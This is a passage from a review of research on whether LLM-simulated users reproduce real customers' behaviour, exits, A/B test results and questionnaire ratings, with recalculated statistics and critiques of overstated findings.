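Their later ranking of 18 assistants, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulated writer, shows the same pattern. In document writing, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for the interaction, and the other scored 5.57. A company could safely reject the lowest-scoring assistant on this evidence, but should not prefer an assistant that scored 9.10 to one that scored 9.08 because of that difference.

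Comparing the GPT-4o rater's results on human and simulated conversations gives an estimate of how much of the error comes from simulating the conversation. When it read the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing, again across the 27 groups. With simulated conversations, the best correlations for GPT-4o were 0.77 and 0.71. The drop was small in tutoring, where the problem largely determines what a student needs to ask, and larger in document writing, where the user supplies much of the content and direction.

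*AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated users' satisfaction with a ranking of twelve conversational search systems by NIST, the US standards agency. The two had a τ of 0.66, meaning that they put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order, and they agreed reliably where the systems clearly differed in quality. In *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), however, three kinds of simulated user disagreed substantially about how to rank the same movie recommenders. One gave a recommender 4.7 for relevance, while the two based on language models gave it 2.4 and 2.8. A team using only one kind would not have known that its ranking depended on that choice.

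### Simulated shoppers beside a live A/B test

An A/B test is a natural benchmark for simulated users because the company already has results from real users. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ran simulated shoppers alongside a live test on Amazon. The test was of an ordinary web page rather than an AI assistant, and the new version hid search filters that had little to do with the shopper's query.

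The live test involved 2 million customers, while the simulation used 1,000 simulated shoppers, 500 for each version, running on UXAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each simulated shopper had a persona and a task, such as finding a well-reviewed smart speaker under $40.

| Average per session | People, old page | Simulated, old page | Simulated, new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
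| Products clicked | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Filters clicked | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

The simulated shoppers bought about 30% more often than people and clicked about 75% more filters, although Lu and colleagues describe purchase rates as comparable and filter use as similar. The difference in filter use matters because the test was about filters. The simulated shoppers also searched and looked at products far less than people did. Their assigned tasks may explain part of this. Lu and colleagues say that both groups had identical task conditions, but it is hard to see how 2 million live customers could have been given shopping tasks.

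For the choice between the two pages, the main result is that 414 simulated shoppers bought something on the new page and 403 on the old one. Lu and colleagues call this increase statistically significant, with a χ² of 5.51. The published counts don't support that:

difference = 414/500 − 403/500 = 0.022

standard error = √(0.817 × 0.183 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.024

The difference is smaller than its standard error, and its χ² of about 0.8 is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The study would have needed about 4,800 simulated shoppers per page to reliably detect a true difference of 2.2 points. Average spending also rose, from $55.14 to $60.99, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was not significant.

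Lu and colleagues report that the live test showed an effect in the same direction as the simulation, but they don't publish people's results for the new page, so the size of the human effect is unknown. The evidence that simulated shoppers can predict an A/B test is therefore one correct direction, which a random guess would get right half the time. In the simulation, older and male shoppers also spent more on the new page, while younger ones spent less. Lu and colleagues say the live test matched this too, but again don't give the human figures.

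Larger collections of past A/B tests are more informative. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) covers 67 comparisons of marketing material, each with 1,000 digital twins of customers from the original experiment. The twins predicted the direction of the effect 70% of the time. But they leaned toward predicting improvement, and most of the past changes had been improvements, so always predicting improvement would also have scored well. The paper concludes that the simulation is not yet useful for launch decisions unless it is corrected against human results.

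*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports that models predicted the right direction in 75% to 80% of 40 tests when they rated the two versions against each other. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. That might be good enough for the paper's proposed use, deciding which ideas to test first.

Simulated users can misjudge the size of a difference even when they get its direction right. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used tests from the media site Upworthy and found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, though calibration closed the gap. In ConvApparel, by contrast, the model reader exaggerated the difference between assistants. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't apply a standard correction and has to collect some human data of its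 own. These A/B studies also seem to have relied mostly on models' judgments of material shown to them, which is easier than working through a task with an assistant.

### Human-likeness and predictive usefulness

It seems natural to choose the simulated user that behaves most like people. Bernard and Balog argue that this depends on its purpose. To train an assistant, a simulated user should respond as people would at each point in a conversation. To evaluate one, it should lead to the same performance score M that people would, within a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses:

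|M(assistant, people) − M(assistant, simulated users)| ≤ ε

Bernard and Balog tested whether the simulated users that behave most like people also reproduce the success rate most accurately. They used five collections of conversations on subjects from bus timetables to online shopping. Each simulated user drew its next action at random, with probabilities taken from one of the collections, rather than using a language model. For each collection, Bernard and Balog ranked the four simulated users built from the other collections by how closely their behavior matched that of the original users, and again by how accurately they reproduced the success rate. Two measures of similarity for each of the five collections gave ten comparisons, and the rankings were negatively correlated in six. In one case, a simulated user was closer to people than another on both measures of similarity but missed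 the success rate by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other.

Part of this disagreement comes from the experiment's design. Most of the conversations had no record of whether the user had succeeded, so Bernard and Balog assigned success with a formula that includes the user's patience and general attitude. The similarity measures use only the sequence of actions, such as asking a question or giving feedback. An impatient, critical simulated user could therefore act just like the original users and still be counted as failing because of its personality setting. The experiment proves that a simulator can meet one goal without meeting the other, but it can't show how often this happens with language models.

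SimulatorArena suggests that simulated users who pass more easily for people can be less useful for rating an assistant. Dou and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of conversations, one human and one simulated, and asked it to pick out the real person. In tutoring, the most convincing simulated students had a persona for writing style and a limit on message length. GPT-4o's accuracy on them was only 5 points from chance, and ratings based on their conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.63. Simulated students with interaction style alone were easier to identify, at 14.5 points from chance, but their correlation was higher, at 0.77. Typos and sentence fragments make a student look human but reveal little about how well a tutor explains things. A student who asks for another explanation after a confusing one provides better evidence of that.

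*SimEval-IR* (2026) shows that realism can still help. It compared simulated users of search engines and found that those whose clicks went about as far down the results page as people's tended to rank the engines more accurately (a correlation of 0.43 across two datasets, and 0.75 in one of them). Realistic session length had a weaker link to accurate ranking, which was not significant across the two datasets. Some of these correlations may be due to one crude simulated user. It clicked according to position and ignored relevance, so its rankings were mostly no better than chance.

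Scores that combine several kinds of similarity, such as the User-Sim Index, are a poor basis for choosing a simulated user to compare assistants. A direct check would be to see whether the simulated user ranks a few versions of an assistant in the same order as people already have.

### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Companies also use simulated users to train assistants, so a mistake about which replies are better gets trained into the product. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Two language models scored each practice conversation. The copies differed only in the simulated user they practiced with. One was a model prompted to play a person, and another was the same model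 fine-tuned on human messages from WildChat.

Afterward, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time.

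Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to several simulated users and let the two scoring models rate the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

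A company that tested only with the prompted user would have wrongly concluded that an assistant had improved by 20 points, when people noticed no improvement, and that two trained assistants were tied, when people preferred one of them. Both fine-tuned users scored the assistant people preferred about 10 points higher. The fine-tuned user in the last row is the better test because none of the assistants had trained with it.

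The fine-tuned users weren't reliable on everything, though. In tests with them, the assistant trained with the prompted user also scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, although people saw no difference. The scoring models may be responsible, since the assistants had been trained to get high scores from them.

Making the prompted user more realistic helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues gave it real opening messages in one version and persona descriptions in another. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real chatbot conversations, the assistant trained with the persona version beat the untrained one 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the basic prompt and 68% for the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model as the prompted user brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the win rate to 75%. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results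 may not hold for the strongest ones.

The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met about 13 percentage points more of WildBench's requirements than the one trained with the basic prompted user. The difference was not significant in math and coding, where the correct answer is usually the same whoever is asking.

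## Simulated users compared with the records of real customers

The people in the Rufus and τ-bench studies were all carrying out assigned tasks, so neither study could test whether a simulated user loses interest when a real customer would. That test requires records of customers who came for their own reasons, could spend their own money and were free to stall, give up or leave.

### Replaying a session step by step

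Researchers can compare a simulated user with a recorded customer by replaying the customer's conversation, since the customer can't start a new one. They give the simulated user the true history up to some point, ask for the next step and compare the answer with what the customer did. Then they discard the answer, add the customer's real step to the history and ask again. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses this design for conversations. The design keeps the history, the partner's behavior and the speaker fixed, so that only the next message varies.

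Here is a made-up record of a monitor shopper:

| True history | Customer's next step | Simulated user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for "4k moniter" | Searches for "4k monitor" | Clicks the first result |
| Then searched for "4k monitor" | Opens an LG monitor | Opens the same LG monitor |
| Then opened the LG monitor | Closes the browser | Clicks "Buy now" |

The simulated user's action matches the real customer's at one step in three. These comparisons are fairer than those in the Rufus study because the simulated user and the customer see the same page after the same history.

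Without replay, though, this simulated user wouldn't have reached the second row. Its first click would have opened a different product, which it might have bought. Replay returns it to the customer's path after every mistake, so errors can't build up over a session. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* that matching single actions therefore can't detect sessions with far too much or far too little exploring. The customer's real history also gives the simulated user hints, since curt earlier messages show how curt the next one should be.

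### Amazon shoppers

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replayed sessions of Amazon customers who had joined a beta test and agreed to data collection. The data cover 230,965 actions in 31,865 sessions by 3,526 customers. Customers made a purchase in 4,432 sessions (14%) and left without buying in the rest.

At each step after the first, a model received the history and a simplified text version of the page, then chose to click something, search or close the browser. An answer counted as correct only if every detail matched, including the exact button or search words. For the last step of each session, the researchers also calculated an F1 score for predicting a purchase.

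| Model | Next action correct | F1 for purchase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 9.34% | 12.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with reasoning | 17.26% | 33.86% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played the twins in the Rufus study, got fewer than one action in ten right. As with the Rufus purchases, nobody has measured how often customers would repeat their own actions, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

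The purchase scores are easier to judge. If 14% of the test sessions also ended in a purchase, a script that always predicted one would have a precision of 0.139 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.139 × 1 / (0.139 + 1) ≈ 0.24

Every prompted model scored below 24%. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, beat the script narrowly without reasoning and more clearly with it.

The reasoning came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote a short explanation for each recorded action. For example, it might explain a click on the filter for four-star products by saying that the customer wanted something with high ratings. These explanations are guesses made after the fact, so they aren't a record of what customers were thinking. Training on them raised the purchase score of all six fine-tuned models, but raised next-action accuracy in only four. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 14.53% to 11.88%.

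Customers searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used filters. They searched again to fix typos or try new words. One customer searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B made the same correction, while Claude clicked on a gift card in the first set of results. Prompted models tended to stick with their first search, use too many filters, and buy or continue the session when the customer had left. The prompt may explain some of this, because it described the user as looking for a product to purchase, although it also explained how to leave without buying.

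Lu and colleagues conclude that simulated shoppers may already be useful for usability testing, where their behavior only has to be generally plausible, but not for A/B tests, where small errors can reverse the result. Several of the same researchers also built AGENT A/B, which uses simulated shoppers to run A/B tests.

### Predicting who leaves, and when

For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected a smaller but richer set of records. Fifty-one Amazon customers shopped as usual over four weeks with a browser extension running, and filled in a survey about themselves. The researchers then replayed 902 actions, 40 of which were exits, to four prompted models.

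| Model | Exits predicted | Exits predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

Of GPT-4.1's 29 exits, 24 came at moments when the customer stayed. A researcher who only counted exits would have missed this, because 29 looks reasonably close to the customers' 40. The customers' exits are a little uncertain, because the extension didn't record a "leave" action. Wang and colleagues added exits when they split the clicks into sessions, partly by looking for gaps in time, so some of these customers may just have taken a break.

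Reinforcement learning can produce the opposite fault. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on Amazon sessions, rewarding it for actions that matched the customer's. The model got 27.72% of actions right, compared with 16.76% after fine-tuning alone, but it was right on 81.84% of exits and only 7.39% of clicks. The published scores imply that about 27% of the test steps were exits, so a script that left at every step would have done about as well overall. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, also reached 27.72%, mostly by predicting exits.

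A fine-tuned model can learn something about when a particular person stops. In *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the OPeRA sessions with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning got 39.58% of actions right, compared with 7.32% for the same model with only a prompt. Removing the persona barely changed the trained model's accuracy on actions, but its score for predicting how sessions ended fell from 79.45% to 59.73%. Shuffling the personas among shoppers lowered that score to 48.41%.

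This is better evidence for personas than the Rufus study provided, but the data come from only 49 shoppers. If the same people appear in both the training and the test sessions, the model could use a persona to identify a shopper and reproduce habits it learned from that person's training sessions. A company testing a product on new customers wouldn't have that advantage.

### Customers who paid and customers who didn't

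Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them made a verified payment. Chen cut off the paying customers' conversations at the payment so that later talk about the purchased service couldn't reveal the outcome.

The main test used 374 conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers. Chen replayed each one up to a point 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. Claude received the parent's real profile, including the child's age, education and income, and wrote the next message. A language model then labeled both the real message and the simulated one with a stage on a depth scale:

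| Depth | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Resisting |
| 1 | Exploring |
| 2 | Engaging |
| 3 | Considering |
| 4 | Deciding |

The bias is the simulated message's depth minus the real one's. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" (scored 0) and the simulated parent asked "How much?" (scored 3), for a bias of +3. In another, the real parent thanked the assistant, apparently to end the conversation, while the simulated parent haggled over the price. Both messages scored 3, so the scale can miss a difference that a salesperson would notice.

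Chen averaged the bias within each conversation and then within each group. The average was +0.396 for non-buyers and +0.092 for buyers, a contrast of 0.304 (p = 0.0002). Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the errors they share. If simulated parents were uniformly friendlier than real ones, both averages would shift equally and the contrast would stay at zero.

| Share of messages | Real | Simulated |
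|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated non-buyers didn't rush to pay. They deliberated, where real parents brushed the assistant off.

Simulated buyers also deliberated too much, and their average bias was only +0.092 because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Their bias was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. For non-buyers, the bias grew from +0.25 to +0.50. Nearly all of the difference in bias between the groups therefore arose late in the conversation, when real buyers were committing themselves and real non-buyers were losing interest.

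### Telling the simulated customer that it may lose interest

A possible remedy is to change the prompt. In 200 conversations, Chen told the simulated parent that it could be uninterested, stall, change the subject or not answer, and that it shouldn't pretend to be interested out of politeness.

| Simulated parent | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary prompt | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
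| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary prompt | +0.428 | +0.098 | 0.330 |
| Claude, new prompt | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

The new prompt made simulated parents more reluctant, whether they represented buyers or non-buyers. The simulated non-buyers came close to the real ones, but the simulated buyers became too reluctant, so the difference between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the model can simulate a lack of interest but can't identify which customers should show it, and that a better prompt won't solve this.

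That conclusion is too strong, because no simulated user could meet the standard it sets. Suppose two parents have the same profile and identical conversations so far. One next writes a message of depth 3 and later pays, and the other writes a message of depth 1 and never pays. A perfect simulated parent, given only this history, would write each message half the time, for an average depth of 2. Its bias would be −1 for the buyer and +1 for the non-buyer. Chen's contrast would then be 2 rather than zero, even though the simulated parent writes each message as often as the real parents do.

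The results with the new prompt look like this, with errors in opposite directions. Non-buyers make up about 72% of the service's customers and buyers 28%, so the average bias for a realistic mix is:

0.72 × 0.098 − 0.28 × 0.187 ≈ +0.02

With the ordinary prompt, the same calculation gives +0.31. Those simulated parents were therefore too interested on average, and their ignorance of the future can't explain this. The new prompt may have fixed much more of the problem than Chen allows. Errors in opposite directions can still average out to near zero, though. It would be fairer to group conversations by how likely a purchase looked from the history, instead of by what happened afterward.

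Another of Chen's results avoids this difficulty because it doesn't separate buyers from non-buyers. After the assistant made a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents' replies and 75.2% of simulated parents' replies showed them considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. When the assistant pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real replies and 10.7% of simulated replies were resistant. A company that used the ordinary prompt to choose between two sales scripts would probably overrate the pushier one.

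### How much one matchmaking service can show

These findings come from one author's study of one company, whose customers were negotiating on behalf of their children. Chen notes that refusals in this setting are often indirect. Customers of an American software company might refuse more directly, which could make their refusals easier to imitate, or they might stop replying. The raw conversations are private, so other researchers can repeat the calculations but can't relabel the messages.

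No person checked the labels. When Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Flash relabel 150 conversations, the contrast was slightly larger, at 0.351, so the result doesn't come only from one model's labeling. Both models could still make the same mistake. For example, a parent who writes "Busy" may be resisting or at work. Of real buyers' messages, 16% were labeled "resisting", which suggests either that resistance often fades or that the models apply the label too freely.

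In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen tested only points at which the real parent had written something, and asked the simulated parent for a message each time. The simulated parents therefore could not go silent, which is the most common way to leave a chat. This makes the study evidence about stalling and resistance, but not about leaving. The evidence about leaving comes from the shopping records, where closing the browser was one of the available actions.

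### Letting the session run

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, let simulated customers leave the conversation. They took 3,866 real customer-service chats from a Chinese mobile app, gave each simulated customer the real customer's profile and the assistant's opening message, and let the conversation run. A chat counted as a success for the business if the customer provided contact details. Real customers did so in 51.24% of the chats, a share close to half because the researchers balanced the sample.

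| Simulated customer | Left contact details | Same outcome as the real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 33.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| TRACER-7B, trained | 50.5% | 79.2% |

Most of the prompted models were too reluctant, so simulated customers do sometimes walk away. Claude's 5.8% may partly reflect caution about sharing personal details, even invented ones. Whether they were too reluctant or too willing, the prompted models matched the real customer's outcome only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

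This study also shows a limitation of replay. When TRACER-7B had only learned to imitate real customers' messages one at a time, just 12.2% of its conversations ended with contact details. The researchers then had it hold whole conversations and rewarded it for following the real customer's changing level of interest and reaching the same outcome, which raised the figure to about 50%.

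## Questionnaire ratings of satisfaction, trust and usability

Customer records show who paid and who left but rarely how they felt, so researchers have to ask them. Several teams have put the same questions to people and to simulated users. How well the answers agree depends partly on whether a team compared averages, whole distributions of answers or individuals.

### The most favorable reports

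In *Synthetic Conversations, Real Insights*, Holldack, Banh and Strobel (2025) had 200 simulated users and 50 people try a prototype assistant that recommends items in conversation, then rate it on a structured questionnaire. They conclude that the simulated users approximated people's behavior and opinions overall but were less precise in the details. They present simulation as an alternative to traditional user studies.

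A sample of 50 people can't support a very exact claim of agreement. Suppose the ratings ran from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups:

standard error = √(1/50 + 1/200) ≈ 0.16

The 95% interval would then extend about 0.3 points to either side of the observed difference. Adding more simulated users would hardly narrow it. Even with a million, the standard error would still be √(1/50), or about 0.14.

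Simulated users can also match the average rating of real users while getting individual questions wrong. If they rated trust half a point too high and ease of use half a point too low, their average over both would be right. The ratings would still mislead a designer choosing between adding source links to build trust and simplifying the menus to make the system easier to use.

In *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, Sharma, Phatak and colleagues claim a "remarkable degree of alignment" between feedback from simulated users and from people. They tested "Quick Add with AI", a button in Walmart's mobile shopping cart, on 16 simulated users, five for Canada and 11 for Mexico, and compared the answers with feedback from 150 people. Both sets of feedback included concerns that the feature would add the wrong brand, a preference for suggestions over automatic additions, and uncertainty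 about how the button differed from an ordinary search.

The study compares only themes in the comments, not ratings or counts. It would have recorded a match on trust even if only 15 of the 150 people but all 16 simulated users had worried about brands.

The procedure also makes it easier for the tool's feedback to match that of real users. The tool receives a description of users' goals and pain points along with the screen design. When its feedback differs from that of real users, the team revises the prompts and runs it again. The paper doesn't say whether the team did this before the reported result. One question was what would discourage people from using the button, which would prompt anyone to name a worry.

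All four authors work for Walmart, and they estimate that the tool could cut spending on research vendors by over 90%. That is a reason to want a second test by people with nothing to gain from the tool, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Sharma and colleagues list several failures of the simulated users. People said things like "This feels strange", while the simulated users gave orderly reasons for their hesitation. The simulated users also sometimes assumed they knew whether the feature was automatic, which real participants did not know. This raises some doubt about the reported agreement on clarity, because a user who already understands a button will tend to find its label clear.

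### Usability scores with no human score to compare

The System Usability Scale (SUS) would allow a more exact comparison, but Tan and colleagues collected no human scores alongside their simulated score of 55 for Recreation.gov. They still conclude that their system finds problems "consistent with human findings".

They also give the website a grade of D, using a scale derived from 446 studies and over 5,000 human responses. This assumes that a score of 55 from a language model means the same as a 55 from a person. The simulated user's ratings during the task give some reason to doubt that. It rated the ease of each of its 14 steps from 1 to 7, and eight of the ratings were 6 or 7, while the other six were 3 or lower. People might give equally extreme ratings to a date picker that ignores their clicks, but none were asked to rate it.

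In an earlier comparison of interviews about household appliances, users simulated by ChatGPT agreed with real users about the core features, but SUS scores differed significantly across the experimental settings.

Evidence on whether simulated users reproduce these questionnaire ratings is scarce. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro looked for peer-reviewed comparisons of synthetic and human participants published since 2023 and found 12. Most were about psychology experiments, surveys and social attitudes. The only one on user experience concerned interviews, and none was a quantitative usability study.

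### Office workers who rated the same ideas twice

Wang and Siu made the most thorough comparison of ratings. They tested distributions and individuals separately and measured how consistent each person's own ratings were. In their study, 51 office workers looked at prototypes of four AI tools for handling documents, such as one that turns reports into audio. For each tool, they answered six questions about its usefulness, its ease of use and their intention to use it, on scales from 1 to 7, and rated how likely they were to recommend it from 0 to 10. They repeated the whole procedure three days later.

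GPT-4o then answered for each person. One version had a transcript of the person's interview, a second had only basic details such as job title, and a third had no information.

Wang and Siu compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, turning ratings of 4 and 4 into 3 and 5 moves each answer one point, so the distance is 1.

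| Compared with people's first ratings | Identical answers | Distance, 1 to 7 scales | Distance, 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, three days later | 44.6% | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Simulated, with interview | 30.0% | 0.227 | 0.487 |
| Simulated, with basic details | 25.9% | 0.393 | 0.513 |
| Simulated, with no information | 25.6% | 1.058 | 1.678 |

The first row supplies the ceiling that was missing from the Rufus study, since people repeated their own rating less than half the time. Wang and Siu note that the version with interviews reached 67% of this ceiling. But the version that knew nothing about anyone reached 57%, mostly by answering 6 out of 7 and 8 out of 10 to nearly everything. A fairer calculation starts from there:

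(30.0 − 25.6) / (44.6 − 25.6) ≈ 0.23

On this measure, the interview closed less than a quarter of the gap between a simulation given no information about a person and the person themselves. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how well they matched individuals.

The interviews helped more with the distribution of ratings. On the seven-point scales, the version with interviews was nearly as close to people's first ratings as their own second ratings were, and it was the only version to give enough low scores. On the recommendation question, it was more than twice as far from people's first ratings as their second ratings were, and hardly closer than the version with basic details. The description "distribution-calibrated" therefore fits the seven-point scales better than the recommendation question.

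The sample may also have helped, since 40 of the 51 participants already had a positive view of AI tools for documents and only two had a negative one. A model that tends to be positive is likely to make smaller errors with such a group than with skeptics. Participants were also judging prototypes of tools they had never worked with, so the study tests first impressions rather than satisfaction after use.

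People and simulated users differed more in their comments than in their ratings. About 30% of people rejected the audio tool outright, and one said they wouldn't use it at work "in any circumstances". Only one simulated user was as dismissive. The others presented even their criticism as advice on how to make the tool acceptable. A product manager reading the simulated users' comments would conclude that the tool needed better security and accuracy, when many people didn't want it at all.

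### The same average with a different spread

Here are ten made-up satisfaction ratings from people and ten from simulated users:

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Simulated users | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Two of the ten people hated the product, but none of the simulated users did. The two groups have the same average rating, so comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

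In the 12 papers they reviewed, Lewis and Sauro count four findings where simulated averages or percentages matched human ones and seven where they did not. For the amount of variation, they count no matches and three failures. In one of the papers, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tried to repeat 14 classic studies with GPT-3.5, and in six of them the answers varied too little to analyze. GPT-3.5 is very old, and Lewis and Sauro warn that findings about particular models go out of date quickly. But satisfaction ratings from the Rufus twins, which ran on a newer model, also varied less than people's.

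Too little spread also causes trouble when a team uses simulated users to plan a study with people. A common rule of thumb for the number of participants needed per version is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

A test would need about 140 people per version to detect a 0.2-point difference in satisfaction, based on the Rufus twins' standard deviation of 0.59, but about 330 based on the human standard deviation of 0.91. A team that used the twins' figure to set its sample size would recruit fewer than half the people it needed and would probably miss the difference.

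Written answers can lose variety in the same way. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared human and simulated answers to one survey question. The usability consultancy had previously asked 604 technology and design professionals what they would call the work of researching people's needs and turning the findings into product recommendations. It then put the question to 120 simulated respondents from a commercial platform called Synthetic Users. About 70% of people and 84% of simulated respondents used a term that included "UX" (user experience). Both sets of answers supported the conclusion that no other name has replaced UX, but the simulated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers.

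Some of that loss of variety is expected, because 120 people would also give fewer distinct answers than 604. A fair comparison would use random groups of 120 from the human sample. But the platform also produced longer, interview-style answers, and the researchers counted every relevant keyword in each one. Longer answers had more room for unusual terms, which makes their uniformity more striking, but also more room for "UX", so the 14-point gap may be partly due to length. The platform sometimes reworded the question as well, which Nielsen Norman Group says could have influenced the answers.

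The simulated survey would have been good enough to identify the most common name, but a team using it to look for a new name would have missed many of the candidates.

### Simulated respondents against a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked whether a simulated respondent adds anything to the predictions of a simple table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. If the table predicts a person's answer as well as a language model does, the model adds no information about that person.

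The study used two large surveys, one of American social attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. Four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a respondent's demographic details and answered in that person's place. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9% of answers correctly, the best model tied with it, and the worst scored 49.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method fitted to the same demographic details, reached 62.2%. On the international survey, the table scored 38.8%, and the models ranged from 17.0% to 27.7%.

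The models did much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, as long as they gave a probability for each option instead of picking one. In the American survey, their distributions then came very close to the human one. A team that needs only the overall distribution can therefore improve its results by asking the model for probabilities.

Simulated ratings can also have the correct overall spread and still be seriously wrong. Suppose the ten people in the example above are five beginners and five experts, and each group's ratings are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, so satisfaction is unrelated to experience. If all the simulated beginners answered 3 and all the simulated experts answered 5, the average would still be 4, but experience would determine every answer. The share of the variation in answers that lies between groups is called η² (eta squared). It is 0 for the real users and 1 for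 the simulated users.

Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in models' answers. Simulated conservatives agreed with each other far more than real conservatives do, and the same was true of liberals. The more capable models exaggerated the influence of political views at least as much as the small model did.

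When Chen and colleagues used simulated answers to identify the demographic group that felt most strongly about an issue, they picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Personas could mislead anyone who uses them to find out which customers like a product, so claims about age groups, like those from AGENT A/B, need a human check.

The surveys asked about politics and values, where stereotypes are strong, and did not involve using a product, so ratings of a shopping assistant may be less prone to this error. The personas were also only short lists of demographic details, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed ones would do better. The lookup table is still a useful model for a baseline. Before paying for simulated ratings, a company could check whether they predict people's ratings better than the average from its last human test.

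### Too kind in one study and too harsh in another

A team could subtract a constant error, but the comparisons with people don't show one:

| Study | Rating | Simulated minus human | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Satisfaction with the product, 1 to 5 | −0.53 | −13% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Would use the assistant again, five points | +0.83 | +21% |
| Zhou and colleagues | How human the assistant seemed, three points | +1.11 | +56% |

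Adding 0.53 to every simulated rating, as the Rufus study would suggest, would have increased the error in the second row from 0.83 to 1.36. The direction of the error can also change between questions in the same study. GPT-5.1, which gave the ratings in the last two rows, rated task completion slightly too low. The error also varies between products. The model that read conversations for Meshi and colleagues exaggerated the difference between a good and a bad assistant, so it rated the good one too high, the bad one too low, or both.

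Differences between the studies could explain some of this. The twins rated their own sessions, while GPT-5.1 apparently rated people's conversations. The studies also used different models and products.

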